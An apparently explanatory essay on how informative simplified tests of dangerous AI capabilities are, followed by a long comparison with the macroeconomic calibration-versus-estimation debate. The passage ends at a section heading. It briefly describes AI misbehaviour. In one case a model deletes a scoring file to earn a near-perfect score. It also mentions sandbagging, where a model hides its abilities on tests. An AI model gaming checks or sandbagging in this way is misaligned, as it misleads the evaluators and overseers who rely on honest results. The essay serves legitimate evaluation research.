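# How to judge whether simplified tests of dangerous AI capabilities are informative

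## What do dangerous-capability evaluations leave out, and what would make one informative?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the largest AI developers, have safety policies that tie decisions about a new system to the results of such tests. An evaluation suite is a set of tests whose results people use together to support one conclusion, such as that a system is safe to release.

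Dangerous-capability evaluations use abstractions, which are representations that deliberately leave out features of the real situation, because a full trial would be unethical in some cases and too expensive in others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example that evaluators can't watch to see whether an amateur with an AI system builds a bioweapon, but they can check whether the system helps with a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen.

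The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance in the real world. This gap is a reason for care, but not for rejecting any particular test, because every test simplifies and the same objection would rule out all of them. A test is informative if its result should change a reasonable person's probability for the claim at issue. A crude test can meet this standard even when a lifelike one doesn't.

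### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the easiest tests to run. The evaluator puts many questions to the model and counts the right answers. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), for example, uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Such tests cover the knowledge a weapon-maker would need but leave out nearly everything the weapon-maker would have to do with it. They also measure that knowledge imprecisely. A model can reach a right answer by understanding, elimination or luck, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out, and it gets the same score each time. A model that works through nine-tenths of a procedure correctly but makes a mistake at the end gets no credit.

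People disagree about how much the missing part matters. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay from August 2024, stresses manual skill, since someone who has never used a pipette may mismeasure or contaminate the sample, and may not know what to ask the AI system when an experiment fails. One reader, who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, replied that this seemed like very weak protection, because many people have spent a month in a laboratory and could teach someone else.

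In an agent task, the model gets tools, often a command line, and a goal that takes several steps. Cybersecurity evaluations usually use capture-the-flag tasks, where the model has to find a hidden piece of text inside a computer system and submit it. The model has to do the work itself, trying something, reading the result and trying again. But Gekker and colleagues describe a problem that the designer of such a task can't fully avoid. Suppose an evaluator wants to learn whether a model can discover new security flaws, and gives it a program that contains one. The model may write the attack from memory if the flaw appeared in its training data, and even if it didn't, the model may look the flaw up online. If the evaluator cuts off the internet, the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers have internet access.

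The score also doesn't show how the model achieved it. In a debugging task that Gekker and colleagues describe, the scoring rule compared the model's output with a file in the test environment. The model deleted the file, printed nothing and received a nearly perfect score.

A simulated network, or cyber range, combines such steps in sequence. The evaluator sets up a group of connected machines, gives the model access to one, and records how far it gets towards another that holds something valuable. Security specialists call moving between machines in this way "lateral movement". The order of the steps now matters, as it does in an intrusion, so if a model can't get past the second machine, the evaluator doesn't learn what it could do on the fifth. But unless the designer simulates them, the network has no staff going about their usual work and no administrator who might question a login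 at three in the morning.

Leaving security products off a cyber range can matter more than everything the range reproduces. Gekker and colleagues consider a decision-maker worried about insiders attacking critical infrastructure. Malicious code that basic security products would catch probably does no damage there, so one threshold they suggest is code that moves through the network with a high probability of escaping standard products. A test on a range without those products can't show whether code meets that threshold.

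Trials with human participants measure uplift, the improvement in what people achieve with an AI system over what they achieve with other available tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The system-alone condition helps show whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. They calculate uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. If people without AI score zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning in itself because the system has made something newly possible.

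Evaluations with human participants do not reproduce a real crime, because the participants do not intend harm and work on a safe substitute for a limited time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists further problems specific to AI: members of the control group may secretly use a chatbot, and the developer may update the model partway through the trial. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and that a trial with enough participants costs millions, so researchers might repeat a trial once a year but not for every new model.

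Even an ideal trial would leave out part of what it is meant to test. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* outlines one in which non-experts each get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from scratch. Half of them have an AI mentor, and the other half have only the internet. For safety, the essay suggests using a virus that scientists know to be defective and having a trained team carry out the most dangerous steps. The trial would therefore not show whether the non-experts could carry out those steps themselves.

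### From a score to a decision

A score describes how one model performed on one set of tasks in one set-up. Using it to decide about release requires three further inferences: from the score to an ability, from the ability to real-world performance, and from that performance to a choice about release or safeguards. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the general form of such inferences as M ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M support an inference I only together with assumptions A. They borrow a comparison from educational testing theory, which likens the inferences to spans of a bridge. If one inference fails, the final conclusion can fail too, even if the others are sound.

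Inferring ability from a score assumes that the tasks call on the ability in question and that the evaluators got the model's best work out of it. Trying to get that best work, through prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. It usually falls short, which is why SecureBio treats scores as lower bounds. A motivated user with time may well get more out of a model than a standard test run does. A model might also recognise the test and hide what it can do, which is called sandbagging. A model that has memorised leaked questions and answers, by contrast, scores above its ability.

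*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that how much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. If the threat is misuse, evaluators have to draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as attackers would. Developers can arrange this by giving evaluators advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, while giving the public only monitored access. If the threat is that the model might cause harm on its own initiative, evaluators have to come close to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to show that evaluators have done so.

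Inferring real-world performance from ability assumes that the test tasks adequately represent the dangerous one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows where this assumption enters a safety case, which is a structured argument that a risk is acceptable. Its example starts from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, breaks this into risk models (a type of attacker, a method and a target), and derives test tasks from each. It ends with a checkable statement, such as that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. Where a test task replaces the real activity, the template adds a separate claim that the task is representative. That claim needs its own evidence, from experts or from experiments with people of known skill.

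Barnett and Thiergart say that a test can support a claim of safety only if success on the test task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. If a system could do the dangerous task without being able to do the test task, failing the test would not show that it is safe. The evaluators must also have thought of every relevant threat. Goemans and colleagues test the easiest familiar attacks, reasoning that a system that is no help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They concede that testing may not be possible for new forms of attack, and rely on monitoring after release for those.

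The last step assumes that the threshold for action is in the right place. Gekker and colleagues want it set before the test, so that nobody argues about it after seeing the result. But in 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4 while still uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold for them, as *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* recounts. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI thought the decision largely justified, although it did not find strong evidence in the existing biology tests that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. These judgements are compatible, because a modest probability of a very bad outcome can justify a precaution.

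### How far a result should move a probability

The likelihood ratio puts a number on informativeness. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however realistic or expensive the test is. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the result should change people's opinions.

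If a system is believed to have a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and the test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 30% of harmless ones, a positive result raises that chance to 25%. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are dangerous and 900 harmless, so the test flags 90 dangerous systems and 270 harmless ones, and 90 of the 360 flagged systems are dangerous. The test flags dangerous systems three times as often as harmless ones, so a positive result triples the odds of danger from 1:9 to 1:3. The test clears 10 dangerous systems and 630 harmless ones, so a negative result lowers the chance of danger to 10 in 640, or about 1.6%.

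An easier test might flag every dangerous system but also 90% of the harmless ones. A positive result would then raise the probability that a system is dangerous only from 10% to 11%, while a negative result would rule danger out. The table adds a hard test and a version of the easy test that misses a few dangerous systems.

| Test | Dangerous systems flagged | Harmless systems flagged | Probability of danger after a positive result | Probability of danger after a negative result |
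|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Easy | 100% | 90% | 11% | 0% |
| Easy, with some misses | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Hard | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7.3% |

Real decisions draw on many pieces of evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes combining them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with probabilities attached, and using evaluation results to inform some of those probabilities. On this view, each evaluation is partial evidence, and no single benchmark can settle whether a model has crossed an intolerable threshold.

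### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Evaluators can use a test to rule a capability out (conclude that it is absent) or rule it in (conclude that it is present), but the table shows why one test seldom does both. To rule a capability out, they need a test that dangerous systems almost never fail. In practice, that means an easy test of a skill every attacker would need. To rule it in, they need a test that harmless systems almost never pass, so it has to be hard and close to the real task.

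Most existing tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* gives two examples from 2024. Models matched biology PhD students on a difficult question set from the UK AI Safety Institute, but this did not show that they could teach a layperson to make a weapon. They did much worse than PhD-level researchers at finding the fault in a failed laboratory protocol, which was reassuring. Once models pass the easy tests too, passing reveals little about whether they are dangerous, and nobody has a harder test ready. Decision-makers may then find the evidence too weak to justify a costly step, even if the system is dangerous.

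Even on an easy test, a negative result rules out danger only if the test misses no dangerous systems, which is Barnett and Thiergart's necessity condition in numerical form. If the test missed one dangerous system in twenty, a negative result would leave the probability of danger at 5.3%, about half its starting value. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests in general were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

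How small the remaining probability of danger has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that safeguards would prevent the harm entirely and that a missed danger is k times as bad as the burden of the safeguards. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/k. The middling test leaves a probability of 25% after a positive result and 1.6% after a negative one. Although the test is informative, its result can change the decision only if k is between 4 and 64. Below 4, even a positive result doesn't justify the safeguards, and above 64, even a negative result doesn't justify going without them.

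For biological weapons a ratio well above 64 is easy to believe, and SecureBio holds that a wrongly reassuring result does far more harm than a false alarm. For the same reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want only lenient corrections when a study tests several hypotheses, because strict ones can hide real risks. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks that new causal claims meet a significance level of 0.005, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05. With the same number of participants, that rule produces fewer false alarms and more misses, so it suits a study meant to show that a danger exists better than one meant to rule it out. False alarms also do harm, though, and Gekker and colleagues warn that needlessly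 strict safety tests hold back useful systems and may erode the trust evaluations need when a real danger turns up.

### Errors that more data removes, and errors that it doesn't

A test can mislead through sampling error, which comes from observing only a limited number of tasks, runs or people. If a model would solve half of all tasks of a certain type, its score on 25 of them will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and on 2,500 by about one. Structural error comes from what the test leaves out or how it is scored, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. If the lack of internet access holds a model 20 points below what it would manage for a real attacker, its score on 2,500 tasks without internet access will still be about 20 points too low.

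ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared vision models for years. Its test set is big enough to keep sampling error small. Yet Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when another group rebuilt the collection by the same procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, apparently because of subtle differences in how the two groups had gathered them. The ranking of the models carried over, which may be enough for tracking progress in computer vision. But a decision about release usually depends on whether a model has passed a fixed level, and the models' scores did not carry over.

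Reducing one of the two errors can also increase the other. Trials with people remove some of the structural error in a question set, but they are expensive, so they have few participants and more sampling error. Using several tests does not automatically help either. Two negative results from the middling test lower the probability from 10% to about 0.2% if the tests fail for unrelated reasons. If both tests miss the same systems because they leave out the same thing, the second result adds no information, and the probability stays at the 1.6% reached after the first.

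Two terms from psychology are useful for describing structural error. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Some puzzles in CSAW, a capture-the-flag competition that several groups have used to test models, require general computer science, such as finding a way through a maze, so a high score on them is weak evidence of skill at attacking systems. External validity is how well a result holds outside the conditions of the test. For example, a test may correctly show that a model can find security flaws, but only in short programs in one language with nobody defending them.

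*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds content validity, which is whether a test covers the whole of an ability or only the part that is easy to measure, and predictive validity, which is whether scores forecast performance in deployment. Evidence of predictive validity would answer most of the doubts raised so far, but it is scarce. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of behaviours such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated none of them high on external validity. Three of the authors made these judgements, and others might rate the studies more generously. It is harder to dismiss their explanation that responsible research may never reach high external validity for the most dangerous properties, because nobody should run the realistic experiments this would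 require.

The two error rates in the worked example were assumed. Measuring the share of dangerous systems that a suite flags would require a set of systems already known to be dangerous, and measuring its false alarms would require a set already known to be harmless. For most real suites, nobody has either. SecureBio, which defends evaluations, grants that the link between their scores and the potential for harm is "poorly understood". Outsiders often lack even the details they would need to make a guess. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results on AI benchmarks of all kinds and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic item needed to reproduce the result.

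This gap can change whether a system should be released without safeguards. Suppose two people see the same negative result on the middling test and disagree only about what share of dangerous systems the test misses. One says 10% and concludes that the system has a 1.6% chance of being dangerous. The other suspects poor elicitation, says 40%, and arrives at 6%. If missing a dangerous system is 20 times as bad as adding safeguards, then safeguards are worth adding when the chance of danger is above 5%, so only the second person should add them.

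## Should a simplified model be judged by known facts or by statistical tests?

Macroeconomists have long faced a problem like that of evaluators, who lack systems known to be dangerous. They can't put a country through a recession to check a model of its economy, and any model they can compute leaves out nearly everything about the country. In the 1980s and 1990s they argued about how to judge such models. Calibrators checked a model against facts already known to economists, while estimators wanted formal statistics, including hypothesis tests. A hypothesis test rejects a stated assumption, the null hypothesis, when the data would be improbable if that assumption were true.

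Hoover (1995), in *Facts and Artifacts*, asked what could justify the calibrators' approach. He wrote that new classical macroeconomics, the school in which it arose, was by then "divided between calibrators and estimators", and he thought the future direction of quantitative macroeconomics was at stake. The division didn't follow the older one between new classical economists and Keynesians. Summers (1991), in *The Scientific Illusion in Empirical Macroeconomics*, favoured pragmatic work without formal tests, and counted a new classical study by Mehra and Prescott on his side and some well-known Keynesian papers on the other.

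### A model economy as a thermometer

Kydland and Prescott (1994), in *The Computational Experiment*, defended the method they had introduced in a 1982 study of business cycles, the swings of an economy around its long-run trend. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published their paper in 1996, followed by two critical papers, one by Lars Hansen and James Heckman and the other by Christopher Sims.

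The method begins with a question that has a numerical answer. They asked how much the US economy would have fluctuated after the Second World War if changes in technology had been the only cause. They hold that a model can be judged only relative to such a question, a position philosophers call adequacy for purpose. They call it "foolish" to reject a model just because it is an abstraction.

They then choose a theory that has already given reliable answers to similar questions. For business cycles they used the standard theory of economic growth, in which output depends on capital, labour and the state of technology. They trust this theory only for some questions, and say it "fails spectacularly" on economic development.

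Next they build a model economy with as much detail as the question needs and the computer can handle. In theirs, identical households decide how much to work, consume and invest, while the level of technology changes at random. A model with identical households would be unsuitable for studying how an ageing population saves. But when another economist, Ríos-Rull, added people of different ages, the estimated contribution of technology to the business cycle hardly changed.

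Kydland and Prescott argue that a model economy has to get questions with known answers roughly right before anyone should trust it on a question whose answer is unknown. They call this step calibration. It comes before the experiment itself, and they compare it to marking a thermometer. The maker marks 0 where the mercury stands in icy water and 100 where it stands in boiling water, then fills in the marks between them using the theory that mercury expands almost evenly over that range. The maker also uses physical theory to correct the marks for places above sea level, such as Denver.

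Their known answers are mostly long-run averages. Labour's average share of national income sets one number in the model's production side. Households work about as many hours as they did four decades earlier despite much higher wages, which indicates how readily people give up free time for more consumption. Because such numbers describe tastes and technology, they should be less exposed to the Lucas critique, the argument that patterns of behaviour observed under one policy may change under another.

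Long-run averages are not facts about booms and recessions, so a model fitted to the averages can still fail to reproduce the booms and recessions. In 1982, though, the two kinds of facts weren't kept completely separate. Gregory and Smith (1987), in *Calibration as Estimation*, quote Robert Lucas, whom they call a sympathetic critic, as saying that Kydland and Prescott took as many numbers as they could from outside evidence and then chose the rest to match some of the business-cycle statistics.

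Finally, they run the experiment. The computer works out what households would do in each situation, draws random changes in technology, and produces an artificial history of the economy. Kydland and Prescott recommend producing many such histories, each as long as the real record, to see how much the results vary by chance.

The comparison with a thermometer makes the method look better than it is in one respect. A thermometer measures temperatures between the two fixed points used to calibrate it. Kydland and Prescott calibrate their model to averages and then use it to measure fluctuations, so they rely on growth theory much more heavily than a thermometer maker relies on the theory of mercury.

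### How much of the business cycle comes from technology?

Economists measure a change in technology by the Solow residual, the part of a change in output that changes in capital and labour don't account for. Kydland and Prescott gave their model random technology changes as large as the Solow residuals in US data. In the first version of the model, the variance of output (its average squared distance from trend) was 55% of the US figure.

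Kydland and Prescott also tried another account of leisure, in which people's recent time off affects how much they value time off now. The estimate rose to near 70%, and this version fitted the data better. They still kept the first version because they wanted more independent support for the new account.

Both versions assumed that all changes in working time came from people working longer or shorter hours, which Kydland and Prescott call probably the most questionable assumption in the theory. In US data, such changes account for only about a third of the quarterly variation in total hours, and changes in the number of people at work account for the rest. Gary Hansen's 1985 model let only the number of workers change, and its economy fluctuated as much as the real one. Kydland and Prescott think that allowing only one kind of change led him to overestimate the role of technology and had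 led them to underestimate it.

In 1991 they allowed both kinds of change. When people could move in and out of work at no cost, all the variation still came from the number of workers, and technology accounted for about 90% of output variance. They then added a cost of moving in and out of work, and chose its size so that the model matched the split between hours per worker and number of workers in US data. With this cost, technology accounted for 70% of output variance.

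| Version of the model | What varies when total hours change | Output variance due to technology |
|---|---|---|
| Kydland and Prescott's first version | Hours per worker | 55% |
| Same, with the other account of leisure | Hours per worker | Near 70% |
| Gary Hansen's version | Number of workers | About 100% |
| Free movement in and out of work | Number of workers | About 90% |
| Costly movement, calibrated to US data | Both | 70% |

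Kydland and Prescott calibrated the cost of moving to a known fact about the labour market, without looking at how it would affect the answer, and this changed the answer from 90% to 70%. The table also shows how much the answer depends on the treatment of labour, which is one assumption among many.

Kydland and Prescott reply that the estimate didn't change significantly after economists added machines that wear out faster when firms use them harder, wages fixed in money terms, or households with different earnings over their lives. This is reassuring about those features, but all of these economists modified the same basic model, so their agreement can't rule out a structural error that the versions share.

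### When a mismatch supports the answer

Bennett McCallum and others objected that the model gets an important fact badly wrong. When technology improves in the model, an hour of work produces more and people choose to work more hours, so the correlation between hours and productivity is almost 1, the maximum. In postwar US data, it is about zero.

Kydland and Prescott call this criticism "misguided" because they never claimed that technology causes all fluctuations. If something other than technology makes people work more, they use roughly the same machines, so each extra hour adds less output than the one before, and productivity falls as hours rise. An economy with both kinds of shock could then show hardly any correlation between hours and productivity, even though a model with only technology shocks shows a strong one.

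A rough calculation with assumed numbers shows how much we could learn from the correlation. Suppose a technology shock raises hours and productivity by the same percentage. Suppose also that all other shocks are unrelated to technology and affect output only through hours, and that 1% more hours produces 0.64% more output, which lowers output per hour by 0.36%. The correlation then depends on technology's share of output variance as follows.

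| Technology's share of output variance | Correlation between hours and productivity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.40 |
| 78% | 0.00 |
| 70% | −0.18 |
| 55% | −0.44 |

On these assumptions, a correlation near zero fits a share of 70% much better than a share of 100%, and somewhat better than 90% or 55%. The mismatch is therefore evidence for a share in the middle. It would be evidence against Gary Hansen's version. Kydland and Prescott acknowledge that if they had found that technology explained nearly everything, the failure to match this correlation would have cast serious doubt on their result.

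Kydland and Prescott's defence depends on shocks that the model leaves out. Christiano and Eichenbaum supported it by building a model that included one such shock, changes in government spending, and showing that the correlation could then be near zero. Without such a model, a defender could explain away almost any mismatch by appealing to unnamed causes. Kydland and Prescott avoid this problem because their theory predicts which way the other shocks should push the correlation, so a correlation near 1 in the data would have counted against the 70% estimate.

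### Does the falsity of all models make tests useless?

Kydland and Prescott argue that hypothesis testing is "not a useful tool for testing theory". Their reasons are that every model of a national economy is an abstraction and therefore false, and that with enough data a hypothesis test will almost surely reject any model in some respect. They had acted on this view in 1982, when they declined to test their model against a less restrictive statistical one, explaining that the test would most likely have rejected their model.

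The premises support part of the conclusion. If a test is certain to reject every model, it is as likely to reject a model that is good for answering its question as one that is bad for it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a rejection shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the model.

But this holds only when the null hypothesis is that the model is exactly true and the data are plentiful. Suppose a model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two quantities and the true value is 0.52. With 120 independent observations, the number of quarters in 30 years, the typical sampling error is about 0.07, so a test will seldom detect the difference. With 100,000, the error is about 0.002, so a test will almost always reject the model, even though it is accurate enough for most purposes. If the null hypothesis is instead that the true value lies within 0.10 of the model's value, the hypothesis is true, and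 more data makes the test less likely to reject it. So researchers can test whether a model is close enough even if every model is false.

In *Some Comments on the Role of Econometrics in Economic Theory*, Eichenbaum accepts that all models are false and, like Kydland and Prescott, has little patience with tests of whether a model is "true". But he finds tests of particular features useful. He and Craig Burnside tested a simple model of the Kydland–Prescott type on US data from 1955 to 1984. The tests did not reject the model on any of five measures of how much output, consumption, investment and hours vary. The standard deviation of output, for example, was 1.92% in the data and 1.83% in the model, each with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

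The same model failed on a different feature of the data. When US output grows unusually fast in one quarter, it tends to grow fast in the next two as well. The model implied almost no such tendency, and sampling error could not explain the difference. Economists took the failure to mean that the model had no mechanism for spreading the effects of a shock over time, and they tried adding several, such as having firms keep workers and machines idle in a slump. A rejection that helps people find the faulty part of a model is more informative than one that only shows the model is false.

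Some rejections do concern parts of a model that nobody cares about. Gallant (1995), in *Comments on Calibration*, cites a celebrated test by Hansen and Singleton that rejected a theory of how people save and invest. The rejection disappeared when Gallant and George Tauchen replaced the formula for people's preferences, which had been a mathematical convenience, with a more flexible one. Gallant blames much of the complaint about automatic rejection on older statistical methods that require such formulas.

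Sims (1996), in *Macroeconomics and Methodology*, argues that economists need probabilistic reasoning because their data are limited and people must make decisions before the evidence is complete. He regards a scientific theory as a way of compressing data, as Kepler's ellipses replace long tables of planetary positions with a few numbers. On this view a false theory can be very good if it compresses the data a great deal and loses little information. The loss has to be measured, and probability offers a way to do that. He thinks people should also treat central banks' models as probability models, "whether formally or informally", if the models are to guide policy.

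Kydland and Prescott side instead with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that all historically significant theories have agreed with the facts only more or less, and that there is no more precise way to say how well a theory fits. This is hard to accept from economists who report that technology explains 70% of output variance rather than 55%, because anyone who relies on that difference needs to know how precise the figures are.

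### Borrowed numbers and missing margins of error

A calibrator takes many of the model's numbers from other people's studies. Heckman (2023), in *Styles of Empirical Research*, calls this going "to the shelf for the estimates". Hansen and Heckman (1996), in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, doubt that those studies provide the estimates calibrators need. Published estimates come from studies of individual households or firms, and few of them may fit a model of a whole economy.

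Published estimates of the same quantity can differ widely. Gregory and Smith cite two studies whose estimates of how strongly people dislike risk ran from 0 to 400, depending on the model. Two careful calibrators can therefore borrow very different numbers and both cite respectable sources. *Testing Calibrated General Equilibrium Models* (Canova and Ortega, 1996), a survey of the field, lists this as a selection bias in the method.

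Gregory and Smith also studied how a wrong borrowed number affects the rest of a calibration. They generated histories of bond prices from an artificial economy, so they knew every true value. They then estimated people's dislike of risk from each history by trying values from 0 to 16 in steps of 0.05 and keeping the one that gave the best match. The borrowed number was the persistence of economic growth from one quarter to the next, which was correct in some runs and wrong in others. The estimates could be reasonable in favourable conditions but were not robust to mistakes in the borrowed number.

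The reason seems to lie in the formulas for their economy, where bond prices vary more if growth is more persistent or if people dislike risk more. A calibrator who assumes too little persistence and matches the variance of prices will therefore overestimate how much people dislike risk. The choice of which known fact to match can matter as much as how closely the model matches it. Here, a calibrator could avoid the mistake by matching the average bond price, which doesn't depend on persistence.

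Kydland and Prescott defend borrowing numbers from other studies because it keeps different branches of economics consistent with each other. A calibrator can't give people one attitude to work in a study of business cycles and another in a study of taxes. They also accept that if plausible values of a borrowed number give very different answers, economists have to measure it better before they can trust the model's answer. Hansen and Heckman similarly recommend that calibration should show microeconomists which gaps in knowledge matter most. Browning, Hansen and Heckman pursued the idea in *Micro Data and General Equilibrium Models* (1999) and stressed the need to know which numbers govern a model's behaviour.

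Hansen and Heckman further ask that researchers routinely report how uncertain their numbers are and how much the results depend on the form of the model. Eichenbaum's work shows why the first request matters. The claim about technology is a claim about a ratio:

share due to technology = variance of output in the model ÷ variance of output in the data

Both variances contain sampling error, because the data cover a limited period and the numbers that go into the model also come from limited data. When Eichenbaum counted both sources of error, he found that the share could be 70%, as Kydland and Prescott claim, but could also be 5% or 200%. The share can exceed 100% because the model economy can fluctuate more than the real one.

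The evidence hardly favours 70% over 5%, although 70% could still be right. For a measuring instrument, this is a worse problem than a known bias. Eichenbaum notes that the width of the range depends on how the early studies chose their numbers and on their assumption that technology fluctuates around a fixed trend, so the range may not apply to every later study.

Kydland and Prescott's repeated simulations show how the results vary from one artificial history to another when the numbers in the model stay fixed, so they do not answer this objection. Canova and Ortega explain that calibrators usually treated those numbers as exact. Eichenbaum's range comes partly from uncertainty about those numbers, which the simulations leave out.

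### When a model matches the facts and still gives the wrong answer

Hansen and Heckman's other request is for reports on how results depend on the form of the model. The best support for it comes from a case that Kydland and Prescott themselves describe. To study how much inflation costs people, Ayşe Imrohoroglu built a model economy in which people hold money as a reserve against a fall in income. Because she built it, she could calculate the true cost of inflation there. She then took a different model, in which people hold money only to make purchases, and calibrated it to data from her artificial economy. This second model grossly underestimated the cost.

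The second model had passed the calibrators' check, since she had fitted it to data from the economy in question. It failed because it contained the wrong reason for holding money, and that reason affects what inflation does to people. Kydland and Prescott call the result "surprising and bothersome", because the way a modeller introduces a feature usually makes little difference as long as the overall quantities match. They say they have little confidence in using existing models of this kind to evaluate how monetary policy should respond to the business cycle. Matching known facts is therefore enough only if those facts depend on the same mechanism as the answer.

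A check against known facts would also be worthless if a model could pass it whatever the economy was like. *Calibration and Real Business Cycle Models* (1997) examined this possibility by calibrating a standard model of the Kydland–Prescott type to data from artificial economies that worked on Keynesian principles. The experiment supported the calibrators, finding that their method was a "discriminating test". So a model can fail the check, although Imrohoroglu's result shows that a wrong model can also pass it.

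If two models both match the chosen facts but give different answers, a calibrator needs some way to choose between them. Hoover thinks calibration has a coherent justification, which he finds in Herbert Simon's work on artificial systems and in philosophers' work on idealisation, but he objects that calibrators have not developed adequate standards for comparing calibrated models. Kydland and Prescott would choose by established theory, as they did when they preferred the 55% version to the better-fitting one. That works while economists agree on the theory. Where theories compete, Kydland and Prescott say only that economists should test them further.

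Gallant worries about what happens when people act on a model that has already failed. He agrees that all sciences calibrate. Researchers studying measles, for example, took the incubation period and life expectancy from standard sources, adjusted the rate of contact between children to match reported cases, and used the model to ask whether epidemics follow a chaotic pattern. He calls such work mediocre statistics and mostly good science. But he also describes how fisheries managers relied on a refuted model of salmon populations. In that model, each adult fish produces fewer young when the population is dense, so more fishing need not reduce the population. This apparently led to substantial overfishing and to hatcheries that damaged the genetic stock of the wild salmon. He says that anyone who calls a model approximately true should specify when its conclusions hold, and then check that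 claim with data.

### Adding error rates and margins to calibration

Several economists tried to answer the complaints about statistics while keeping the calibrators' simplified models. Gregory and Smith noticed that repeated simulation already supplies most of what a formal test needs. In *Calibration as Testing* (1991), they revisited Mehra and Prescott's study of whether a simple model could explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Mehra and Prescott had compared the model's average returns with historical ones and judged the match by eye.

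Such a comparison becomes a test once the researcher has fixed every number in the model. A computer uses the model to generate many artificial histories, each as long as the real record, and calculates the average returns in each. This gives the distribution the averages would have if the model were true. Suppose a researcher rejects the model whenever the extra return on shares differs from the historical figure by more than 2 percentage points. If 150 out of 1,000 histories from the model fail this check, the rule rejects a true model 15% of the time. Statisticians call this error rate the size of the test, and Gregory and Smith calculated it for Mehra and Prescott's comparison.

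An error rate of this kind tells a calibrator how much disagreement chance alone could produce. It doesn't tell anyone how good a false model is, because Gregory and Smith calculate it on the assumption that the model is true. Mark Watson's *Measures of Fit for Calibrated Models* (1993) deals with that problem. Canova and Ortega write the general idea as

y = x + u

where y is the actual data, x is what the model produces, and u is whatever the model misses. Watson asks how small u could possibly be. A calibrated model doesn't specify how its errors relate to its own output, so he chooses the relation that makes the errors smallest. The result is a lower bound on what the model fails to explain.

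A model can do well on this measure for one feature of the data and badly for another. In Burnside and Eichenbaum's study, output has a standard deviation of 1.92% in the data and 1.83% in the model. The smallest possible error therefore has a standard deviation of 0.09%, and its variance is about 0.2% of the variance in the data, so by this measure the model is almost perfect. But Eichenbaum reports that when Watson looked at how the variation divides between fast and slow movements, standard models of this type fit badly. They imply that output growth varies about equally at all frequencies, whereas actual growth varies a good deal at business-cycle frequencies. Burnside and Eichenbaum found the same fault in the quarter-to-quarter pattern of growth.

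Canova suggested a way to show how uncertainty about numbers borrowed from other studies affects a model's answer. A calibrator would usually set people's dislike of risk at 2 and try a few values on either side. In Canova's alternative, as he and Ortega describe it, the researcher takes a range such as 0 to 20, weights the values in it by how well published estimates support them, and does the same for the other numbers. A computer then draws a complete set of numbers at random according to those weights, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of answers that lets a reader see whether the choice among reasonable sources makes much difference.

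Christiano and Eichenbaum changed how researchers choose a model's parameters by estimating them from data, with a standard error for each. They then checked the model against other features of the data. When Burnside and Eichenbaum did this, their estimates were close to the values that calibrators were already using. The method added a margin of error for each parameter and for each comparison with the data.

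Statistics can also help establish the known facts. Lucas had advised economists to trust a model more if it responds as a real economy does to shocks whose effects they already know. Eichenbaum objects that Lucas never specified how close the responses should be, or how to find out how a real economy responds. He thinks statistical studies can sometimes show how it responds. Studies with a wide range of assumptions consistently find, for example, that short-term interest rates fall after an unexpected expansion of the money supply. Simple Keynesian models and simple models of the Kydland–Prescott type with money added both imply that rates rise. Both fail to match a fact that bears directly on monetary policy, and a check against long-run averages would not have revealed this failure.

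### What each side conceded

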